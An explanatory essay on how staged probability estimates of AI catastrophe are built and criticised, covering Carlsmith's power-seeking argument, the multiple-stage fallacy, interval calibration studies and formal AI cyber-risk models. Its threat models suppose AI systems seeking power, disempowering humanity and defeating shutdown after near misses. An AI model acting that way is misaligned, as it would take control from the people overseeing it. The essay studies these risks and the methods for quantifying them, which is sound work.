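The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. One is for the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. The other is for the loss of human power. He noted that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from the end of human control, and people might still respond effectively at that point.

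He also warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. The product ranged from about 1% with low-end figures for the steps to about 40% with high-end figures, though sampling from a range for each step narrowed this spread somewhat. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Such swings are hard to avoid with six steps, as some simple cases show.

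| Probability of each step | Product of three steps | Product of six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 65% | 27% | 8% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |

Six steps at 46% each multiply to Carlsmith's low total of 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to his high total of 40%. A thoughtful person could waver between 46% and 86% within a few hours on a question like whether governments will respond in time to an AI disaster.

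In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The note he added to the report gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he changed. Raising only the fifth step, from 40% to 80%, would have brought the total to 10.3%.

The steps were more useful for showing where Carlsmith and superforecasters disagreed. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the estimates superforecasters gave when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked them his questions. Their medians for the first three steps were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his. For the last three they were 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower. The superforecasters were about twice as confident as Carlsmith that people would have strong reasons to build such systems and would find safe ones much harder to build. But they thought it about 50 times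 less likely that this would then end in catastrophe.

Part of that difference is about values. Carlsmith considers the last step, whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, largely a question of ethics. A good forecasting record doesn't give anyone special authority on that question. Without that step, the gap shrinks from a factor of 50 to about 20.

The superforecasters' medians for the separate steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole path was 1%, five times as high. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products. A reader could quote either figure as the superforecasters' view.

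### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this way of estimating in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to warn about AI. His example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall.

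By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put the chance at 74%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

Yudkowsky makes three separate criticisms of estimates like Silver's:

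- People don't condition enough on the earlier steps. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals. Even someone who knows the chain rule tends to learn less from an imagined surprise than from a real one.
- People avoid figures near 100%. The market price in March implied something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident from a pundit. Anyone who refuses to give such figures can make any event look improbable by listing enough steps, and a skeptic has a motive to list more.
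- People leave out other routes to the same result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, gives an example that Yudkowsky had missed. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, and Trump won so many delegates beforehand that no fight took place.

The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. If Silver had kept his first four figures and used the market's 74% for the rest, he would have got 4.6% and still been badly surprised. Most of his pessimism came from the early stages, which the comparison with the market doesn't test. The traders in March also knew how large Trump's lead was, while Silver's later figures assumed only that Trump had survived the earlier stages. Events with a 2% chance also happen occasionally.

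Defenders of staged estimates point out that the chain rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are correct, their product is correct for any number of steps. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post therefore disliked the word "fallacy", because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding an error in it.

Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors freeze a body and someone later revives the person. Yudkowsky called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his figures already assumed success at the earlier steps. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up, so he was not a motivated skeptic.

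Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having already been surprised several times. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed why this matters for cryonics. If a body stays properly frozen for long enough, the most likely explanation is that cryonics has become popular and successful, which also makes it more likely that the technology for revival exists. To account for this, Kaufman would have had to adjust about 30 probabilities for a change that is not listed in any of them.

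Kaufman's best evidence for the method is that companies routinely predict sales by estimating how many people will pass each step towards a purchase, which he says works much better than guessing the final rate directly. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, used staged estimates all the time. In both settings, people soon learn how accurate their estimates were. A company can count how many visitors clicked and how many paid, but nobody has observed even one case going through the later steps of Carlsmith's argument.

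### Splitting survival into steps

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, applied the criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of about 50%. The answer then approaches 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

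Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-step version, using probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, well below the 12.5% implied by Soares's argument. But Carlsmith had deliberately kept his figures consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is a weak test.

Soares's figures for the three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give a 77% chance of catastrophe. He then tried the six steps, expecting a lower total, and got 69%. He took this as a sign that he too was making the error he had described. But going from three steps to six lowered his estimate by only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith differed by 72 points on the three-step version. Most of their disagreement was about AI, including how hard it is to make systems safe and whether a trillion-dollar accident would come as a warning before a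 fatal one.

Soares also showed that an author can break survival into parts instead. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research community is competent. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 22.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Soares did not endorse these numbers. They illustrate how a cautious person can put the chance of catastrophe at either 5% or 77.5%, depending on whether they break catastrophe or survival into a list of required conditions.

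Carlsmith replied that the conditions must actually be necessary for the outcome. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or if a clumsy research community faced an easy problem. A product equals the probability of an outcome only if the outcome requires every step and the steps together guarantee it. Carlsmith's own steps guarantee a catastrophe because the last one is the catastrophe itself, but one could happen without all of them. He therefore called his product a lower bound and thought the true figure was perhaps a percentage point or two higher.

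He also argued that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. A critic who refuses to split that claim into parts will overestimate its probability. In a forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith made the same point about AI, writing that people can miss how much a claim assumes if they don't split it up.

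### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five ways humanity might escape, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

| Escape | Chance that it works | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
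|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice near misses and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog found even a 2.6% chance appalling and urged readers to look for jobs in AI safety. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that he had explicitly assumed that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed, and that even misaligned AI that gave no warning wouldn't be certain to kill everyone. In Silver's case, by contrast, a candidate who had passed the early stages was very likely to pass the rest.

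Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objects in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying "given the earlier steps" doesn't mean a person has really imagined them. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be an easy or a hard problem, and that ordinary training and better methods each fail 5% of the time if it is easy and 55% of the time if it is hard. Each then fails 30% of the time overall, as in the blogger's table.

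If the two failures were unrelated, both would happen 9% of the time. In this model both happen 15% of the time, because when ordinary training fails, that is strong evidence that the problem is hard. Better methods then fail 51% of the time. Using 51% in the table raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. If people facing a hard problem were also worse at recognizing near misses, so that the 60% fell to 30%, the total would be 7.7%. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that his figures already allow for all this, and no one can tell from the figures alone whether they do.

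Harms also criticized taking an "outside view" of each step, or relying on general experience instead of the details of the case. He imagined someone asking whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Multiplying a 99% chance of survival over 100 years implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, even though 99% sounds suitably modest for a distant year like 2093.

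The omitted routes matter more here than in Carlsmith's report. Harms mentions a single rogue system among many safe ones, a gradual loss of human influence without any attack, and people using an obedient AI to commit some horrific act. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put the last of these at 8%, about three times the 2.6% total for the routes in the table. The 2.6% figure therefore leaves out most of his probability of an AI disaster.

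Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that his 10% for the first escape includes the possibility of a global ban on superintelligence. A legislator who sees the 2.6% estimate and decides that a ban is unnecessary would be relying on a number that is low partly because a ban might happen.

### How lists and details raise estimates

Psychologists have mostly documented errors in the opposite direction, in which people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. One is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade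 Poland and the two countries would then break off relations, and gave 0.47% on average. The second group gave a higher estimate for a less likely outcome because the invasion made the story easier to believe.

A vivid account of how AI takes over can work the same way. The AI researchers who rated extinction more likely when the question named a cause may have made this error. Splitting such a story into steps is a good remedy because it forces people to notice how many things have to happen.

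The unpacking effect, by contrast, comes from listing alternatives. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the share of US deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%, which was closer to the true share of about 92%. But listing causes also raised the estimate for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, further from the true share of about 8%.

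A short list of causes can lead people to underestimate the causes it omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major causes, the probability people assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose to only 14%. People who read a list of routes to catastrophe will probably also give too little weight to the ones its author left out.

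Each step in a staged estimate of catastrophe is also a chance for the catastrophe not to happen, as the blogger's table shows. Someone who lists five ways to escape may overrate safety for the same reason that the students overrated unnatural deaths, and listing five ways for AI to kill everyone may have the opposite effect. The forecaster Eli Lifland complained about a related bias in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith's steps led people to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how humanity could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

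### Checking a staged estimate

A reader can test any staged estimate with a few minutes of work:

- Guess the final probability before multiplying. If the guess and the product differ by a factor of five, as the superforecasters' figures did, find the step that feels wrong and decide which number to trust.
- Before judging a late step, write down why the earlier ones happened. If one explanation covers several of them, such as "AI safety turned out to be hard", calculate the product once with it and once without it, and average the two according to how likely the explanation is.
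- Merge some of the steps and estimate again. A total that rises a lot with fewer steps depends partly on how the author cut up the question.
- Split up the opposite outcome too. If one path to catastrophe gets 5% and one path to survival gets 22.5%, the other 72.5% belongs to futures on neither path.
- Add a line for routes that are not on the list, and give it a number.
- Look for steps that assume somebody will act on the danger, and take them out before using the total to decide whether to act.
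- Change one figure at a time. Moving Carlsmith's fifth step between 20% and 80% moves his total between 2.6% and 10.3%. If the decision would be the same at both ends, there is no need to settle that step.

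## Optimistic and pessimistic bounds, and what happens when they are combined

Trying a low and a high value for one step of an estimate shows how much that step matters, provided the true value probably lies between them. People tend to choose bounds that are too close together. But when they multiply several low bounds together, or several high ones, the resulting range is often too wide.

### How often the truth falls outside

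The classic experiments on this are in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969). They asked Harvard Business School students, who all knew the basics of decision analysis, to estimate ten unknown quantities. For each quantity, the students gave two extreme values and a middle range that should contain the truth half the time. The researchers described the extremes differently to different groups.

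| Extremes the students had to give | How often the truth should fall outside | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | never | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | no set figure | 38% |

How the question described an extreme value hardly mattered, apparently because students had one idea of an extreme and gave it regardless. Their middle ranges were also too narrow, and about two-thirds of the true values fell outside them.

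Alpert and Raiffa then showed other students how badly they had done and urged them to spread their extremes further apart. In two of these groups, the share of true values outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 23%, when it should have been 2%. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy told 37 graduate students to check that their middle ranges had an even chance of containing the true value. Most of the students who adjusted a range after this check made it narrower.

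People still set their ranges too narrow when they have good data. In a 1973 experiment, Brown asked 31 people about 14 quantities, such as the US consumer price index at the end of 1970, and gave them the historical figures for each. Their 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past values as their range.

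Later studies found much the same for 90% ranges, which typically contain the truth between 30% and 60% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) concluded that the main cause is that people give ranges too narrow for what they know, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the truth 49% of the time, which fits the experiments well.

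Even experts often give ranges that are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and university students for ranges on questions about both the technology industry and the students' university. People's ranges on their own subject were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts' ranges contained the truth no more often than novices' did. In physics, new measurements of constants such as the speed of light have often fallen outside the error bars of the old ones.

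Weather forecasters are an encouraging exception. In two studies from the 1970s, they gave temperature ranges that should have missed the actual temperature 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. But forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, which nobody estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe can do.

### What "optimistic" and "pessimistic" mean

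Project planners often ask for three figures: an optimistic one, a most likely one and a pessimistic one. A standard formula, from a planning method called PERT, turns them into an average:

average = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

If a project could take 4, 7 or 16 months, the formula gives 8 months. The usual rule for estimating the uncertainty in that figure divides the 12 months between the extremes by six, which gives a standard deviation of 2 months. This treats the bounds as close to the limits of what is possible. But suppose the person who gave them meant a 5% chance of finishing before 4 months and a 5% chance of taking more than 16. On a bell curve, those points are 3.3 standard deviations apart rather than six, so the standard deviation is 3.6 months. If they meant a 25% chance at each end, it is almost 9 months.

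A reader of the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) had met this problem at Ratings Central, a service that rates tournament players. The service asked tournament directors to imagine the best and worst new player they expected, and divided the difference by six. This did not work, but dividing by four did. Another reader used to add a margin to project costs for anything they had overlooked, and sometimes a second margin because they expected to have to negotiate the total down. The second margin made the total higher than the cost they actually expected.

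Bounds in AI strategy are seldom clear. Ord wrote that the figures in his table could easily be three times too high or too low, but "easily" might mean one time in three or one time in twenty. Showing that one of his figures is five times too high would therefore refute him only under some readings of "easily".

### Other ways to ask for a range

People give better ranges when asked for probabilities instead of values. In a 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, one group named values for given probabilities, such as the population that Canada had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Their 98% ranges missed the true value 34% of the time. Another group gave probabilities for given values, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people. The ranges implied by their answers missed only 5% of the time. Each group had fewer than ten people, and the values in the questions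 may have been hints about the true answers. Nobody can honestly offer such hints about the risk of extinction, because choosing the values requires some idea of the answer.

Estimating the two bounds separately also reduces overconfidence. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, cites a study that compared two ways of getting an 80% range. The range contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave it all at once, and 57% of the time when they separately gave a value they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high.

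In a four-step method, experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. According to the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, ranges from this method contained the truth 68% of the time when they should have contained it 80% of the time, a much smaller gap than in earlier studies. The method works partly because people can keep the range that comes naturally to them and estimate how likely it is to contain the truth.

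In his Carnegie Mellon dissertation, Uriel Haran went further by dividing the entire range of possible values into intervals and asking people for the probability of each, so they had to consider values they would otherwise have ignored. This reduced the excessive narrowness of their estimated ranges and sometimes eliminated it.

The essay with Mandelkern argues that narrow ranges are often reasonable, because people value being informative as well as being right. A guest who expects to arrive at about 5:30 does not tell the host "between 5 and 8". One reader replied that this explains the narrow ranges people give in daily life but does not excuse them when a researcher has asked for a 90% range. The reply is convincing for anyone who plans to use the answer in a calculation. But because people often narrow their ranges to be informative, a casual range in a podcast or blog post should not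 be read as a 90% range.

*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* suggests correcting for narrow ranges by writing down a natural range and then widening it by a fixed factor. If people's 50% ranges contain the truth a third of the time, they need to be about 1.5 times as wide. For positive quantities, the range should be widened on a logarithmic scale. In the post's example, an estimate of the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage, a first range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards became 13,000 to 150,000. The answer was 89,214, which was already within the first range.

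The psychologist Jon Baron, who read the idea before publication, doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently and thought it more promising to change how people approach the question. Real errors also include more extreme misses than a bell curve predicts, so a factor that corrects 50% ranges may leave 90% ranges too narrow.

### Multiplying all the lows and all the highs

Suppose the funder in the invented grant calculation, which gave 3 in a million, puts a 90% range on each factor, from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate.

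| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| Share of the risk from this problem | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the project solves it | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of success owed to the extra funding | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Product | 3 in 10 billion | 3 in a million | 3 in 100 |

Multiplying the low estimates together, and then the high ones, gives a range whose ends differ by a factor of 100 million. The grant saves about two lives in expectation at the pessimistic end and 240 million at the optimistic end. Many people conclude from this that the calculation is worthless.

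But the true range is much narrower if the factors are independent, because all four are unlikely to be near their lows at once. To see how much narrower, assume that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The calculation takes four steps:

- On a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. Here that distance is one order of magnitude, so the standard deviation of each factor is 1/1.645, or 0.61 orders of magnitude.
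- Unrelated errors grow with the square root of their number on a logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation of the product is √4 × 0.61, or 1.22 orders of magnitude.
- The 90% range of the product therefore extends 1.645 × 1.22, or two orders of magnitude, either way. That is 3 in 100 million to 3 in 10,000.
- The product of the lows is four orders of magnitude below the best guess, which is 3.3 standard deviations. The chance that the truth is lower still is about 1 in 2,000.

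The funder began with bounds that each had a 1 in 20 chance of being passed, and combining them produced a bound with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being passed. The range of 3 in 100 million to 3 in 10,000 is still very wide, but someone choosing between this grant and a second one with an effect of 1 in 100 could now confidently choose the second.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a funder who likes a project tends to overrate several factors at once. If every pair of factors has the same correlation r, the 90% range extends 2 × √(1 + 3r) orders of magnitude in each direction.

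| Correlation between factors | 90% range of the product | Chance that the truth is below the product of the lows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in 100 million to 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.25 | 7 in a billion to 1 in 750 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.5 | 2 in a billion to 1 in 230 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 | 3 in 10 billion to 3 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

Multiplying all the lows or all the highs is therefore correct only if the factors move together perfectly.

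These figures also assume that the funder's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. If they contain it only half of the time, as in the experiments, each factor is about 2.4 times as uncertain on the logarithmic scale. Even with independent factors, the 90% range of the product then extends almost five orders of magnitude in each direction, which is wider than the range from the product of the lows to the product of the highs. The chance that the truth is below the product of the lows rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 11. The calculation breaks down at the upper end, because no share or probability can exceed 100%. So a funder who multiplies extremes may get a reasonable range, because multiplying extremes overstates the uncertainty, which offsets the understatement in the original ranges.

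### Compounding conservatism

The same arithmetic applies when environmental regulators estimate the danger of a pollutant. They multiply quantities such as its concentration in water, how much water a person drinks, the years of exposure and the chemical's potency. To be safe, a regulator may choose a high value for each. Critics call the result compounding conservatism, because several moderately cautious choices multiply into an extremely cautious estimate.

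Suppose a regulator multiplies several factors together and sets each one high enough that its true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding it. If the factors are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, the true product has a 1% chance of exceeding the estimate with two factors, a 0.2% chance with three and a 0.05% chance with four. The level of caution therefore depends on the number of factors in the formula, not on a decision by the regulator.

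Multiplying high values can rank dangers in the wrong order. Defenders of the practice answer that underestimating a poison is worse than overestimating it, which is a good reason for caution about a single chemical but doesn't solve the ranking problem. For example, one risk might have the same four uncertain factors as the grant, while scientists have measured another at 1 in 1,000, give or take a factor of two. Multiplying high values gives 3 in 100 for the uncertain risk and 1 in 500 for the measured one, so the uncertain risk seems fifteen times as urgent. Yet the 95th percentile of the uncertain risk is only 3 in 10,000, well below the best guess for the measured risk. Spending money on the uncertain risk first would probably protect fewer people.

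A regulator can avoid this by using realistic ranges for the factors and choosing a cautious percentile of their product. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) accept that setting a limit on AI risk may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. They think lower-bound estimates, or ones that only get the direction right, may be good enough for choosing between safety measures.

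### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The grant's best guess of 3 in a million is a median. The mean, which a funder needs to calculate expected lives saved, is about 50 times as large. The mean of a lognormal quantity equals its median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. One order of magnitude is 2.303 in natural log units, so s is 2.303/1.645, or 1.4, for each factor. Each factor's mean is therefore 2.66 times its median, and the mean of the product of four independent factors is 2.66⁴, or about 50, times the product's median.

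The expected number of lives saved rises from 24,000 to 1.2 million, although the funder has learned nothing new about the project. The highest 5% of possible values contribute 88% of the mean, and there is a 92% chance that the true number is below the mean.

Some of those high values are impossible. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it gives each of the two factors with a best guess of 10% a 5% chance of exceeding 100%. If the funder caps every factor at 100%, the mean drops to about 29 times the median, or 700,000 lives. Correlation between the factors makes the problem worse. With a correlation of 0.5 and no cap, the grant would on average reduce the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is more than the funder's best guess for the whole risk.

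When ranges span orders of magnitude, the mean depends mostly on the shape of the upper tail. People know least about this part of the estimate, and choosing a lognormal curve determines its shape.

### From the Fermi paradox to AI

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, 2018) shows how misleading an average can be. The galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life should apparently have arisen many times, yet nobody has seen any sign of it beyond Earth. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying a single best guess for each of several factors, such as the share of stars with planets.

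"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives every star a 1 in a billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and practically no chance of being empty. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range many times, the average is still 100, because a few draws produce a huge number of civilizations. But the median is only about nine, and the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The paper also found that an empty galaxy was quite plausible with realistic ranges for the factors, so the galaxy's silence was no paradox.

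Alex Bates applied the idea to AI in 2022 in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps based on Carlsmith's, on the assumption that somebody invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by randomly picking one respondent's answer for each step.

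About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate of the risk. Low forecasts are so common because a single low answer can reduce the product by a larger factor than a single high answer can increase it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Lowering one of them to 10% reduces the product to 0.8%, but raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%.

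This is all correct, but it does not show that the risk is 1.6%, because the fall to that figure comes almost entirely from the choice of the geometric mean. When a computer draws the probability of each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The ordinary average of the artificial forecasts should therefore be close to the original 18.7%, and Bates mentions perhaps 15% in the conclusion.

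The comparison with the Fermi paradox also fails because Bates's quantity is already a probability. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the chance that the number of civilizations is zero, and the average number is a poor guide to that. But someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 49% should assign it a probability of 25%, the average of the two.

### Averaging probabilities geometrically

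An employee of the foundation behind the contest, commenting in a personal capacity, explained the objection with two coins. A fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% or 1% of the time, so the second coin has a 50% chance of heads overall. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%, and the same method gives 9.9% for tails, so the two probabilities add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

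Bates replied that the essay used the geometric mean of odds, which solves this problem. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, and their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%. But this method fails in less symmetrical cases. For risks of 1% and 49%, it gives about 9%, far below the correct 25%. Someone who believed the 9% would refuse a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it does not, although the bet gains $5 on average.

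Geometric averaging has a better justification when the numbers are different people's opinions. If three equally well-informed forecasters give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, the ordinary average of their probabilities is 3.4%, almost all of it from the most worried forecaster. The geometric mean of the odds is 1 to 100. Geometric averaging treats the differences between people as errors around a shared judgment, while ordinary averaging treats each person as possibly right. Several commenters considered the geometric mean of odds a sensible default for combining forecasts, though others, including Ord, have disagreed.

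Most of Bates's artificial forecasts combine answers from different people, so they are neither of these. Combining answers this way lowers the average when some people are more worried than others at every step. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% for each of six steps and another gives 30%. Their estimates of the whole risk are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 4.7%. Bates's respondents were less divided than that, and when they estimated the whole risk directly, they gave 23.2% on average, not much above 18.7%. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlations between the steps.

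In the discussion, Bates cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread. If the world is probably either fairly safe or very dangerous, a plan for a medium risk may suit neither case, and finding out which is true could be very valuable. The foundation's employee agreed that spreads can matter, but pointed out that the same 10% risk can be split in many ways, such as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The split helps a funder only if it separates things the funder cannot change, such as how hard the technical problem is, from things a grant might affect, and differences between survey answers do not do that. Even Bates's lowest figure changed the practical advice little. Bates compared 1.6% to the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, and said that accepting such a risk would take very hard thought.

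### Formal risk models

Some recent models of AI risk use ranges throughout the calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They made one version without AI and others with AI systems of different abilities.

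Nine cybersecurity experts used the four-step method to supply the numbers for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's limits and stated confidence, which gave "highest plausible" a definite meaning. They then used a computer to draw many sets of values from the curves and multiplied the values in each set. All the values in a set came from the same expert, which avoids the mixing that distorted Bates's forecasts.

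The experts' answers produced a result so skewed that the mean increase in damage was above the 75th percentile. A small share of very bad outcomes pulled the mean up, much as in the grant example. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Human experts are expensive, so for the other eight kinds of attack the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware model, where they had both sets of answers, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower and its ranges were narrower. The increase in total risk estimated from the human experts' answers could be more than ten times as large as the increase estimated from Claude's.

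Narrow ranges even affected the direction of some results. In two of the nine models, AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the language model had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges from the version without AI with narrower, more symmetric ones. That lowers the mean even if the typical attack is no less harmful, so some of the apparent benefit of AI came only from the narrower bounds.

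The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also doubt that experts can account for rare, enormous losses by widening a range, and suggest modelling those losses separately.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see correlation as a wider problem. Most current models treat their factors as independent, and modellers rarely justify this. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45, so a more detailed model needs many more guesses about how its factors are related. The added detail can make the output look precise while making it more sensitive to poorly known numbers.

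The models also cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so several workshop participants thought that many of the results are best read as lower bounds on the total risk. However, a model that leaves out some scenarios can still overestimate the risk from each one it includes.

Nobody has checked the models' totals against actual outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in these models have not occurred, and records of even ordinary cyberattacks are poor because victims and criminals both keep quiet. Researchers can test some parts of the models, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's figure for that step. Such a trial would not test the estimates of how many hackers there are or how much damage they do.

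Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and looking for conclusions they share. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same result for which defence would prevent the most. That shared result is much stronger evidence if the modellers got their numbers independently than if they asked the same few experts, or the same language model, for the bounds.

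## Very small and very large probabilities

Some risk models produce probabilities as low as one in a billion. Few people who build such models would claim to make a serious mistake only once in a billion attempts, so the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the estimate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability. It is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

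P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. The possibility that the model is sound contributes just under 1 in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the model's figure.

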